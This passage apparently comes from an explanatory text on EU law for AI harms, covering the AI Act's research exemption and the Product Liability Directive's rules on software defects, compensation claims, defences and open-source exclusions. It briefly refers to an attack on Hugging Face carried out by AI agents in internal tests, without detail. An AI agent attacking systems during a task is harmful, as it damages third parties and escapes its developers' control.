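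The Act might have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the agents using it were running in internal tests. The attack also took place about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine began. Rules based on role can therefore have gaps too, because a provider's duties under the Act depend mostly on a sale and the danger in this case began in the laboratory.

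The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation instead of fines. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link if she shows that it is likely.

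Suppose a company sells a home assistant that uses another developer's model, and a defect in the model makes the assistant delete a family's photographs. Restoring them costs €3,000. The family can claim the whole sum from the company that made the assistant, or from the developer if the company built the model into its product. The two can then argue about who should bear the cost. If both are outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. This is one answer to the problem of many hands, because the family doesn't have to work out how much each company contributed to the damage.

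Manufacturers have a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. They can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. But a manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough, and a developer whose staff had seen warning signs would find the defence hard to use. Member states may also remove it for some products.

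The directive would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia even if it had already applied, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the loss of private data. Companies and public bodies have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

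The hobbyist with the open-weight model may be in a weaker position as well. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so if volunteers made her model, she could not sue them under the directive. If a manufacturer sells her a product that contains the same model, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the model, but the volunteers still are not.
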